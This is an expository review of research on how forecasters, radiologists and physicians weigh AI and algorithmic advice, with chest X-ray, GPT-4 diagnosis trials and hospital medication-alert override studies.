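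Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid people online to decide whether statements were true or false, with probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o as advice. When the AI was confident, participants would have been right more often if they had followed it. They gave the AI's predictions about the right weight but relied too heavily on their own judgment. At least 7.7% of their wrong answers came from combining the two badly. Earlier researchers studying medical diagnosis had instead blamed too little confidence in the AI. If overconfidence is the main problem, telling people how accurate they are may help more than telling them to trust the AI.

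The kind of task also matters. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not need tailoring to an individual. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan gives forecasting product sales as an example of a task for which people prefer AI. The preference for AI was also stronger in studies that showed the AI and the human to separate groups, as most of Logg and colleagues' experiments did.

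Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on consumers and found a small average preference against AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this resistance is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

These averages can't show how much accuracy people lose. People who prefer human advice lose no accuracy if the human is as good as the algorithm. Those who prefer the algorithm can still rely on it too little, as Logg and colleagues' participants did when they gave it a third of the weight they should have.

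### Using the same weight in every case

People can also lose accuracy by failing to vary the weight they give a statistical forecast from one case to the next. Goodwin and Fildes (1999), in *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, studied sales-like data with a regular pattern and occasional disruptions from events such as promotions. A statistical method can project the regular pattern, but promotions may be too rare for it to estimate their effects. Forecasters would therefore do best to leave the statistical forecast alone in ordinary periods and use it as a starting point when there was a promotion. Instead, they changed it in ordinary periods, when it was highly reliable, and ignored it during promotions, when it would have been an ideal baseline. Having the forecast improved accuracy under some conditions, but by less than it could have.

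*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they knew something useful that the algorithm did not. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

Suppose a model forecasts sales of 100 units every week. In an ordinary week, a manager guesses 80, and averaging the two gives 90 when 100 would be better. The next week, the manager knows that a promotion will add 50 units and guesses 150. Averaging now gives 125, which includes only half of the promotion's extra sales. Giving the model's forecast a weight of 0.5 is too low in the first week and too high in the second.

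Raising the manager's trust in the model would improve the first forecast and make the second worse. In the demand experiments, showing people which facts the algorithm had used, so that they could tell what it was missing, helped more and cut prediction error by 25%. Another intervention, which discouraged averaging and encouraged people to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, cut error by 34%.

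### How far the results apply to professionals

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers who could earn a few dollars at most. Higher stakes might make people use a model more carefully, or make them less willing to give up control. When Dietvorst and colleagues paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, participants became more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less often than under stricter payment rules.

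*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory experiment on simulated court decisions in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they already agreed with the algorithm. In another experiment, advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm's.

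The few results on professionals suggest that they give advice even less weight than the public does. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public. The professionals discounted advice heavily whatever its source, and among people who received advice from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. However, the accuracy comparison covered only three events, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them. It put the chance of Western sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016 at 12%, and the sanctions came on December 29.

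Surveys also suggest that many professionals make little use of formulas. Dietvorst and colleagues cite one in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used them for clinical predictions. In another survey, of 240 firms, those that used algorithms for forecasting made smaller or fewer mistakes, but they may also have had better data or more predictable sales.

Professionals may be right to give a model little weight if they have information it lacks. Most of the laboratory tasks gave participants no such information, so those tasks could not measure how much it improves forecasts. Company planners often have some, and *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* reports that their changes to forecasts improved accuracy on average at three of four companies.

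## Experiments in which clinicians received AI advice

In these experiments, doctors diagnose or plan treatment for test cases, usually drawn from real patients, with or without AI advice. Unlike participants in most of the laboratory tasks, the doctors sometimes have information about a case that the AI system does not have.

### Clinicians, AI and the two together

Researchers can measure how well clinicians do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well clinicians do with the AI's advice. One way to summarize these results is to calculate how much of the AI's lead the clinicians gain by having its advice:

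share of lead gained = (clinicians with AI − clinicians alone) / (AI alone − clinicians alone)

Suppose clinicians score 70% alone, the AI scores 90%, and clinicians with the AI score 75%. With the AI's advice, the clinicians closed a quarter of the 20-point gap. This suggests they discounted the advice, because they would have scored 90% by copying every answer.

This result does not prove that physicians discounted the chatbot's advice. A chatbot's answer depends on the question, so a physician who types a vague question may never see the good answer that researchers obtained with a carefully written prompt. Other physicians may not read the output at all. To establish discounting, researchers need to know what advice each clinician saw and what that clinician would have decided without it.

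*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments on many kinds of task. People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better.

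Under this demanding comparison, clinicians who improve from 75% to 85% with the help of an AI that scores 90% count as a loss, although their patients would be better off than without the AI. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't show that AI advice makes people worse. The split fits the idea that choosing when to override takes skill at the task itself. People who are better than the AI can probably recognize many of its mistakes, while people who are worse override good advice along with bad.

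### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) reports the most informative experiment on discounting by clinicians. In it, 227 professional radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, assessed past patients from Stanford's health system. The AI was CheXpert, an academic program from 2019 trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays to estimate the probability of each of several conditions. The main results cover two of these conditions, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung that may be fluid, pus or blood) and abnormalities of the heart and the center of the chest.

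Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray, so radiologists who saw the history had information that the AI did not.

In the largest version of the experiment, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' cases, 15 under each of four conditions. Another 33, at a hospital group in Vietnam, read all 60 of their cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case so that they would forget the earlier one. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. The two smaller versions make it possible to compare a radiologist's judgments of the same patient with and without advice.

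Few chest conditions have a definitive test, and doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients whose scans already look suspicious. To avoid this selective labels problem, Agarwal and colleagues had five experienced chest specialists assess every patient, and counted a condition as present if the average of their probability estimates exceeded 50%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with the specialists, who may sometimes have been wrong.

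By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but it did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%, so the history held useful information.

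The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. AI predictions helped when they showed high confidence that a condition was absent, and when the radiologists were unsure. They did harm when the predictions were uncertain, or when a radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent.

### Two mistakes in using the AI's evidence

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal Bayesian reader, who combines the two sources of evidence exactly as probability theory requires. The comparison uses odds, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The strength of the AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio: how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if not. The model of a radiologist is:

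log(final odds) = *d* × log(odds without AI) + *b* × log(likelihood ratio)

Both *b* and *d* equal 1 for the ideal reader, but the best estimates for the radiologists were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. The radiologists gave their own reading nearly full weight and the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight an ideal reader would give it.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI's prediction is nine times as likely if the patient has the condition as if they don't. If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, an ideal reader multiplies the initial odds of 0.25 by 9 and gets a probability of 69%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist gets 34%.

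These radiologists did worse with the AI than without it in many cases, which underweighting alone can't explain. Someone who only underweights good evidence still adjusts their judgment in the right direction, so they would gain less from the AI than the ideal reader but would never do worse with it. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists also commit a form of correlation neglect, treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading although both come from the same X-ray.

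People who treat an AI's prediction as separate from the evidence they already have can adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 40% chance. On its own, that prediction is evidence for the condition. But suppose the radiologist has already seen a large opacity and thinks the chance is 70%. If the AI usually gives about 80% to patients who have both such an opacity and the condition, 40% is lower than expected, and the radiologist should become less confident. A radiologist who makes this mistake becomes more confident instead.

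The next table groups the radiologists' assessments by how much the AI's prediction actually added to what they had already seen. Error is the difference, in percentage points, between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict of 0% or 100%, and it averaged about 22 points.

| What the AI's prediction added | Share of assessments | Radiologists' change in error with AI | Ideal reader's change in error |
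|---|---|---|---|
| At least as much as it appeared to | 25% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Less than it appeared to | 52% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Evidence in the opposite direction | 23% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

By these figures, the ideal reader would have cut the average error across all assessments by nearly 8 points, or about a third, while the radiologists did not cut it at all. Some of the ideal reader's advantage may come from correcting the radiologists' poorly calibrated probabilities, so the loss from misusing the AI is probably somewhat smaller. Only a little over a third of the shortfall came from cases where the radiologists should have moved further in the direction they were already going. The rest came from cases where the AI's prediction added less than it seemed to or should have moved them the other way.

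In a survey after the experiment, only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate. Before starting, they had read about its accuracy and seen 50 examples of its output. A chance to earn a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a patient was healthy, so the problem was not a reluctance to rule out disease, perhaps for fear of lawsuits. Telling them to trust the AI more might increase the gains in the first group of cases, but it would push them further in the wrong direction in the last group.

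Other researchers have reanalyzed the data. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which also reports a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, finds that both the participants in that experiment and the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Radiologists differed widely, and 48% improved with the AI, but experience did not reliably predict which ones would. According to Agarwal and colleagues, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately.

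Each radiologist used the program for a few hours at most, and practice may change how people use such tools. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed a hospital system that introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The share of the AI's positive findings that radiologists rejected fell from 30% to 12% by the second year.

### Dividing cases between people and AI

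If radiologists combine evidence badly, a hospital might do better to decide in advance who handles each case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division of cases for airspace opacity, assuming that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that an unnecessary follow-up is half as bad as a missed condition. On that scale, radiologists working alone made mistakes equivalent to about 12 missed conditions per 100 patients.

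If a missed condition costs society less than $100, the AI should read almost every scan. As that cost rises, radiologists should take over more of the scans on which the AI is uncertain, up to about half of all cases, and in most of these they should not see the AI's prediction. The best division of cases leads to fewer costly mistakes than having radiologists read every scan, with or without AI, and saves radiologists' time. If radiologists were ideal readers, far more cases would go to a radiologist and the AI together.

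These calculations assume that radiologists would behave in the same way if they received only the harder cases. Agarwal and colleagues tested that kind of assumption in their later fact-checking experiment with members of the public. They first measured how often people judged statements correctly at each probability the AI could give. People would have done better to follow the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, but between those values they did better than the AI. When the AI's probability was 50%, following it was no better than tossing a coin, but people were right 62% of the time. The researchers then tried several arrangements with new participants.

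| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Both arrangements that divided cases between people and the AI did better than the AI alone, so people added something that the AI lacked. But almost all of the benefit came from assigning cases well. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases left to them added only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

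Agarwal and colleagues have since estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o and people responded to its probabilities in the same way. Working alone with web search, Sol would be right on 86.4% of statements, compared with 83.0% if people made every decision with its advice. The best division of cases between people and Sol would raise accuracy only to 86.7%, with people deciding 14% of cases. By the same method, people who saw GPT-4o's probabilities did slightly better than GPT-4o alone. So the loss from people's discounting can grow as AI improves, even if their behavior doesn't change. The comparison is imprecise because 12 of the 20 apparent Sol errors that the researchers checked involved a wrong or ambiguous answer key.

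The two experiments suggest different causes of discounting. The radiologists underrated the AI, whereas members of the public mainly overrated themselves. The public gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's a weight of 0.8, when the ideal for each is 1 if the evidence is independent. Agarwal and colleagues hypothesize that professionals may have a better sense of their own ability but be more suspicious of outside advice, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

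Moehring suggested two remedies in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. One is to train people to combine probabilities, which is hard. The other is to train AI systems to look for whatever the human is likely to miss, even if this makes the AI less accurate on its own. The AI's evidence would then be closer to independent of the human's, so treating the two as independent would be only a small mistake.

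### Physicians using language models

With large language models, physicians now have to describe the case to a chatbot and interpret several paragraphs of text, so there are more ways to miss good advice before they can decide whether to discount it.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, which is several generations behind today's models. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave points for plausible diagnoses, findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

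The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Access to GPT-4 therefore closed about an eighth of that gap, though the data are compatible with anything from no gain to closing about half of it.

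The trial did not record whether physicians rejected correct suggestions, so its results do not show that they ignored a better diagnostician. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and more than a quarter of them had used such a chatbot once or never. For the GPT-4-only test, which consisted of three runs, the researchers refined a prompt until it worked well. The scoring may also have favored GPT-4, because it rewarded listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a chatbot does quickly and a physician with an hour for six cases may cut short. Goh and colleagues suggested poor prompting as one explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested neither this explanation nor the possibility that physicians dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

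Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used the same cases and scoring but made prompting much easier. Seventy physicians watched a demonstration, then pasted each case into a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions. One group consulted it from the start. The other group wrote down their own answers first and pasted those in too, and the system then pointed out where their answers differed from its own analysis.

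Physicians scored 75% without the AI, 85% when they consulted it first and 82% when they consulted it second. The paper gives the AI's score as 90% in its summary and 87% in its detailed results. Depending on which is right, consulting the AI first closed between two-thirds and four-fifths of the gap between physicians and the AI, and consulting it second closed about half. The remaining gap was not statistically significant.

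This makes it likely that much of the gap in the 2023 trial came from how physicians obtained the advice, not from a refusal to follow it. The comparison is imperfect because Everett and colleagues recruited different physicians a year later, when more physicians were used to chatbots, and changed how the AI presented its conclusions. Discounting may still explain part of the remaining gap. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who consulted the AI first scored 9 points higher than those who consulted it after committing to an answer.

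That difference may also have arisen because the AI repeated some of the mistakes of physicians who consulted it second. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyze each case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway.

GPT-4 measurably improved physicians' scores in a trial of treatment decisions, which it had not done in the original diagnosis trial. In 2025 the same group published *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, in which 92 physicians answered questions about managing five cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. They still did no better than GPT-4 alone, according to *Physician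 clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. Both trials let physicians write their own prompts, but the tasks, the information available and the scoring differed, and any of these could explain the different results.

These trials cannot show how many patients are harmed when doctors discount advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. Many of these errors may begin when a clinician doesn't ask a necessary question or order a necessary test. Written cases leave out that part of the work, so doctors who make fewer errors on them by using advice better might not prevent the same share of errors in a clinic.

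### When the advice is wrong

Clinicians who follow advice more readily will also follow more wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, and incorrect advice pushed accuracy well below what participants achieved without advice. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. Multiplying the odds by ten would raise a 50% chance of being right to 91%.

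The same review reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an AI's answer is hard to check. Explaining the AI's reasoning does not reliably prevent this and sometimes makes wrong advice more persuasive. This complicates any plan to raise trust across a whole hospital, because the less experienced staff who may gain the most from accurate advice are also the least able to spot wrong advice.

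Whether the gains outweigh the harm depends on how often the advice is right. If correct advice raises a clinician's accuracy by *g* points and wrong advice lowers it by *h*, advice helps on average only when the share of it that is correct exceeds:

break-even share = *h* / (*g* + *h*)

If right advice adds 10 points and wrong advice subtracts 30, the AI must be right in more than 75% of cases for its advice to help overall. If clinicians learned to reject half of the wrong advice while still accepting the right advice, the AI would only have to be right in more than 60% of cases.

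Gains and harm can be compared in the same units in two of the experiments. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first and then consulted the AI could revise their final diagnosis and next steps. Their scores on these rose in 52 cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12 cases, by a total of 13, so the gain was nearly eight times the harm. Among the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues, gains and harm were almost equal. Averaged over all assessments, AI predictions reduced error by about 2.4 percentage points in the cases where they helped and increased it by about 2.6 in the others.

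Differences between the AI systems probably explain much of the contrast. GPT-4 performed much better than the physicians on those written cases, so most changes of mind were improvements. The X-ray program was often uncertain and lacked the clinical history, and the radiologists could not tell how much its predictions added to their own reading. More capable models should lead to fewer harmful changes of mind, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to notice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based assistant in a setting closer to ordinary practice, where it made suggestions while physicians were still questioning simulated patients. The paper also reports a sign of overreliance.

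## Hospital records of overridden medication alerts

Those experiments used test cases, but hospital prescribing software logs decisions about real patients. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that the software at two Saudi hospitals generated about 4.4 million alerts and that clinicians overrode 95% of them. When researchers have checked samples of overrides against patients' charts, they have usually found that most were justified, so a high override rate alone doesn't show that overriding alerts does much harm.

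### From alert to chart review

When a clinician orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's record and a set of rules, which many hospitals buy from a commercial supplier. The rules cover allergies, drug interactions, duplicate prescriptions, excessive doses, and drugs that are risky for older patients or people with poor kidney function. If the order breaks a rule, an alert interrupts the clinician, who can cancel or change the order or override the alert.

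Some systems ask clinicians to pick a reason for overriding an alert from a menu or type one in. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that the most common reasons were "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. When the reason is "will monitor", the log doesn't show whether anyone monitored the patient.

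Clinicians may also respond usefully to an alert that the log records as overridden. For example, a doctor who keeps both drugs after an interaction warning but orders an extra blood test has followed part of the advice. In a survey by Weingart, Simchowitz and Shiman (2009), 63% of clinicians said that in the previous month they had responded to alerts in ways other than stopping or changing the prescription.

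To judge whether overrides were appropriate, researchers write criteria for each type of alert, usually from guidelines and clinical experience, and reviewers apply them to a sample of charts. Poly and colleagues report close agreement between reviewers, with kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). This means that reviewers apply the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong. Both reviewers will also miss anything a patient told the doctor that never reached the chart, and may count a sensible override as inappropriate.

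The samples can also be unrepresentative. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) sampled eight overrides of interaction alerts from each of the 62 primary-care prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. The share may differ among prescribers who override less.

### Override rates and how many were appropriate

Override rates have been high for decades. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, found rates of 49% to 96% in 17 papers and concluded that overriding may often be justified. An early study, *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (2003), covered 3,481 alerts at five practices, where physicians overrode about nine in ten. Twenty years later, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*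 found a 92% override rate for interaction alerts at one hospital.

The share of overrides that reviewers consider appropriate varies much more, especially between types of alert. Nanji, Seger and Slight (2018), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied three years of alerts at a large teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. About 60% of overrides were appropriate overall, including 98% for duplicate drugs and 96.5% for allergies. The share was only 26% for alerts that recommended a different drug because of the patient's age, and 2% for those based on kidney function. In an earlier outpatient study by some of the same researchers, clinicians overrode 53% of alerts. Reviewers judged 53% of those overrides appropriate, ranging from 12% for kidney alerts to 92% for allergy alerts.

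Clinicians often have good reason to dismiss an allergy alert, because the allergy record may be imprecise. In one set of 99 overridden alerts for acetaminophen, a common painkiller, only 10 patients had a recorded allergy to acetaminophen alone. The others had a recorded allergy to a product that combined it with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone, and the other drug may have caused the reaction. Clinicians also rely on the patient's history with a drug. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds of their accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had taken the drug before.

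The software makes a large difference. In May 2015 Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own prescribing system, whose alerts it had tailored over time, with a commercial one, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. The table compares two studies of the hospital's intensive care units, using figures collected by Poly and colleagues. The earlier study is Wong and colleagues' review of more than 47,000 overrides.

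| Type of alert | Overridden, 2009–2011 | Of these, appropriate | Overridden, 2016–2017 | Of these, appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% | 94% | 84% | 83% |
| Drug interaction | 56% | 84% | 92% | 82% |
| Kidney function | 74% | 27% | 97% | 88% |
| Age | 87% | 57% | 2% | 14% |

Clinicians overrode nearly all the kidney alerts in the new system, but the share of appropriate overrides more than tripled. That increase probably overstates any improvement in their judgment, because about half of the kidney overrides in the later study involved electrolytes such as potassium. The old system had no kidney alerts for electrolytes, and the researchers considered the new ones clinically insignificant. Clinicians accepted almost all the new age alerts, which the researchers thought might be the most specific to the patient. Reviewers found only 3 of the 21 age overrides they examined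 appropriate.

### Injuries after overrides in intensive care

The same team's later Boston study, published in 2018, followed patients to see who was harmed. It covered six intensive care units between July 2016 and April 2017. The software generated 24,231 alerts of five types, and clinicians overrode 88.5% of them. The researchers chose 2,448 overrides of alerts they considered frequent and clinically important, and two pharmacists judged 81.6% of those overrides appropriate.

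Other reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' verdicts, then looked for adverse drug events (injuries from the use of a medication). They counted only the kind of harm the alert had warned about. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides, and 56 events followed. Poly and colleagues report the rates by alert type.

| Type of alert | Events per 100 appropriate overrides | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides |
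|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Drug interaction | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Dose | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Age | 0 | 11.1 |
| Kidney function | 0 | 30.8 |
| Published overall rate | 2.74 | 16.5 |

The published overall rates are unweighted averages of the five rows, although interaction alerts made up about three-quarters of the sample. Pooled figures calculated from the rates and totals would be roughly 2 and 13 per 100. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were six times as high after an inappropriate override (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.7). That interval looks too narrow for only 56 events, and should run from 3.6 or lower to 10.4 or higher.

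The drug had definitely caused only 4 of the 56 events, and the other 52 had other possible causes. Thirty-six of the events were prolonged QT intervals, which show on a heart tracing when the heart is slow to recover electrically after each beat. The researchers counted any corrected interval above 500 milliseconds as an adverse event because it can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, but most patients with such a reading do not develop one.

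The way reviewers judged appropriateness may also have exaggerated the difference. One of their criteria was the patient's QT interval before treatment, so patients who already had a long interval were probably more likely to be placed in the inappropriate group. These patients were also more likely to exceed 500 milliseconds whatever drug they received, and the statistical adjustment did not include the starting interval.

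In the most serious case, a patient arrived with an interval of 535 milliseconds and was taking ritonavir, an antiviral drug. Clinicians gave the patient quetiapine for agitation and overrode an alert about adding trazodone, a sedating antidepressant. The patient's heart stopped, and they died a few days later. Reviewers concluded that the override was possibly related.

Some of the extra harm was probably real. Three of the four definite events followed alerts that the drug matched a recorded allergy. But appropriate overrides also carry risk, and they are much more common. In *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides*, reviewers judged almost 90% of overrides appropriate. According to Poly and colleagues, 1.3 events followed every 100 appropriate overrides of dose alerts, compared with 5.0 for every 100 inappropriate ones. If those rates apply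 to the whole sample, about two-thirds of the events followed appropriate overrides.

### Whether the alerts are accurate advice

An alert's positive predictive value is the share of its warnings that are correct. It can be low even when the software detects most dangerous orders, because dangerous orders are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 orders would injure a patient, and the software flags 90 of those and 10% of the safe ones. It displays 90 correct alerts and 990 false ones, for a positive predictive value of about 8%. The same problem affects sepsis warnings and other alarms for uncommon events.

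In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers found that 28 of 382 alerts in an emergency department (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the share for all alerts may be higher. Physicians did not override 182 of the alerts. At most 28 of these were relevant, so physicians accepted at least 154 irrelevant alerts. Most studies review only overridden alerts, so they miss this kind of overreliance.

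If we count an alert as right whenever overriding it was inappropriate, we can apply the formula for net override loss to these studies. The net loss is −63 correct decisions per 100 overrides in the Boston intensive-care study and −20 in the study by Nanji and colleagues, so clinicians did better than they would have by obeying every alert. But for the kidney alerts in the Nanji study, the net loss is 96 per 100. By the reviewers' standard, those alerts were accurate and clinicians were wrong in nearly all of their overrides.

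This calculation is rough because an alert can be correct about a danger even when continuing the drug is the best choice, and because it does not account for the severity of errors. In the Boston study, obeying all 2,448 alerts could have prevented at most 56 events, but would have changed about 2,000 orders that the pharmacists considered appropriate. That is at least 36 unnecessary changes for each event prevented, which might be justified for a cardiac arrest but is doubtful for an abnormal reading that soon returns to normal. Withholding the drugs could also have done harm, a risk that researchers have measured in a trial of an alert that was hard to override.

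### The estimated national cost

Inappropriate overrides could still do considerable harm nationally because hospitals order so many drugs. *The national cost of adverse drug events* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2018) estimated the cost of these overrides in US hospitals for 2014. Each rate in the table is that row's total divided by the total in the row above.

| Step | Implied rate | National total |
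|---|---|---|
| Adult hospital discharges | | 29.7 million |
| Medication orders | 36 per discharge | 1.07 billion |
| Alerts | 7.4 per 100 orders | 78.8 million |
| Inappropriate overrides | 7.0 per 100 alerts | 5.5 million |
| Adverse drug events | 3.6 per 100 inappropriate overrides | 196,600 |
| Cost of treatment | $4,400 to $9,200 per event | $871 million to $1.8 billion |

The number of discharges comes from a national sample of hospital stays. To estimate the number of orders, Slight and colleagues used records of 40,990 patients at Brigham and Women's Hospital, who had an average of 40 orders each. Their three regression models gave somewhat lower national totals, of 1.02 to 1.07 billion orders. They took the model's other inputs from earlier research. The final cost is a range because they used two estimates of the cost of treating a preventable event. Both estimates exclude lawsuits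 and the patient's own losses.

The cost estimate multiplies its inputs, so the least certain input affects it most. The two treatment costs differ by a factor of about two, but the rate of inappropriate overrides is less certain. Slight and colleagues put it at 7 per 100 alerts, while the Boston intensive-care results imply about 16 and those of Nanji and colleagues about 29. Using these higher rates would raise the estimated cost two to four times.

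The number of injuries per inappropriate override is even more uncertain. Replacing 3.6 per 100 with the published intensive-care rate of 16.5 would give about 900,000 events a year. That seems too high, because intensive-care patients are unusually vulnerable. Also, AHRQ, the US government's health-quality agency, counted about 1.6 million hospital stays with an adverse drug event from any cause in 28 states in 2014, and some of those patients had been harmed before they arrived. Counting only events definitely caused by the drug, which made up one in 14 in the Boston study, would reduce the national total to about 14,000 events and the cost to less than $130 million.

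A further assumption is that following the alert would have prevented the injury. The dose-alert rates cast doubt on this because patients also had events after appropriate overrides. If the two groups of patients were otherwise similar, about a quarter of the events after inappropriate overrides would have happened even if those overrides had been no riskier than appropriate ones.

Using one Boston hospital to represent the country adds more uncertainty because hospitals set up their alerts differently. Van der Sijs, Mulder and colleagues (2009), in *Drug safety alert generation and overriding*, found that a Dutch hospital's software issued alerts on a third of orders, compared with 7.4% in the American estimate. Multiplying the Dutch alert rate by the American injury rate would almost certainly exaggerate the harm, because a system that issues so many more alerts probably has a larger share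 of irrelevant ones.

Slight and colleagues also estimated that clinicians and pharmacists spent 175,000 hours responding to the alerts, at a cost of $16.9 million. That is about 8 seconds and 21 cents per alert. *An empirical model to estimate the potential impact of medication safety alerts* (Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky, 2009) calculated that it took more than 300 alerts to prevent one adverse drug event in outpatients. Responding to 300 alerts would cost about $64, far less than treating an injury. So even a system that was usually wrong would be worth having if its only drawback were the time spent on alerts. The greater harm may be that so many false alerts affect how clinicians respond to the correct ones.

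### Alert fatigue

*Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* cites van der Sijs's definition of alert fatigue, in which alerts take so much time and mental energy that clinicians override important ones along with irrelevant ones. A doctor who dismisses every alert unread will miss all 90 correct warnings in the earlier example. This can still seem like a sensible way to save time because, with a positive predictive value of 8%, the doctor will be right 92% of the time.

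The records offer only indirect evidence of how often this happens. In the Boston study, reviewers judged that 31% of overrides of potentially life-threatening allergy alerts were inappropriate, which could happen if clinicians had stopped reading alerts carefully. But there were only 29 such overrides, and clinicians in the same units accepted almost every age alert. The Dutch prescribers also distinguished between types of alert, canceling 20% of orders after a duplicate-order alert, 11% after an overdose alert and 2% after an interaction alert.

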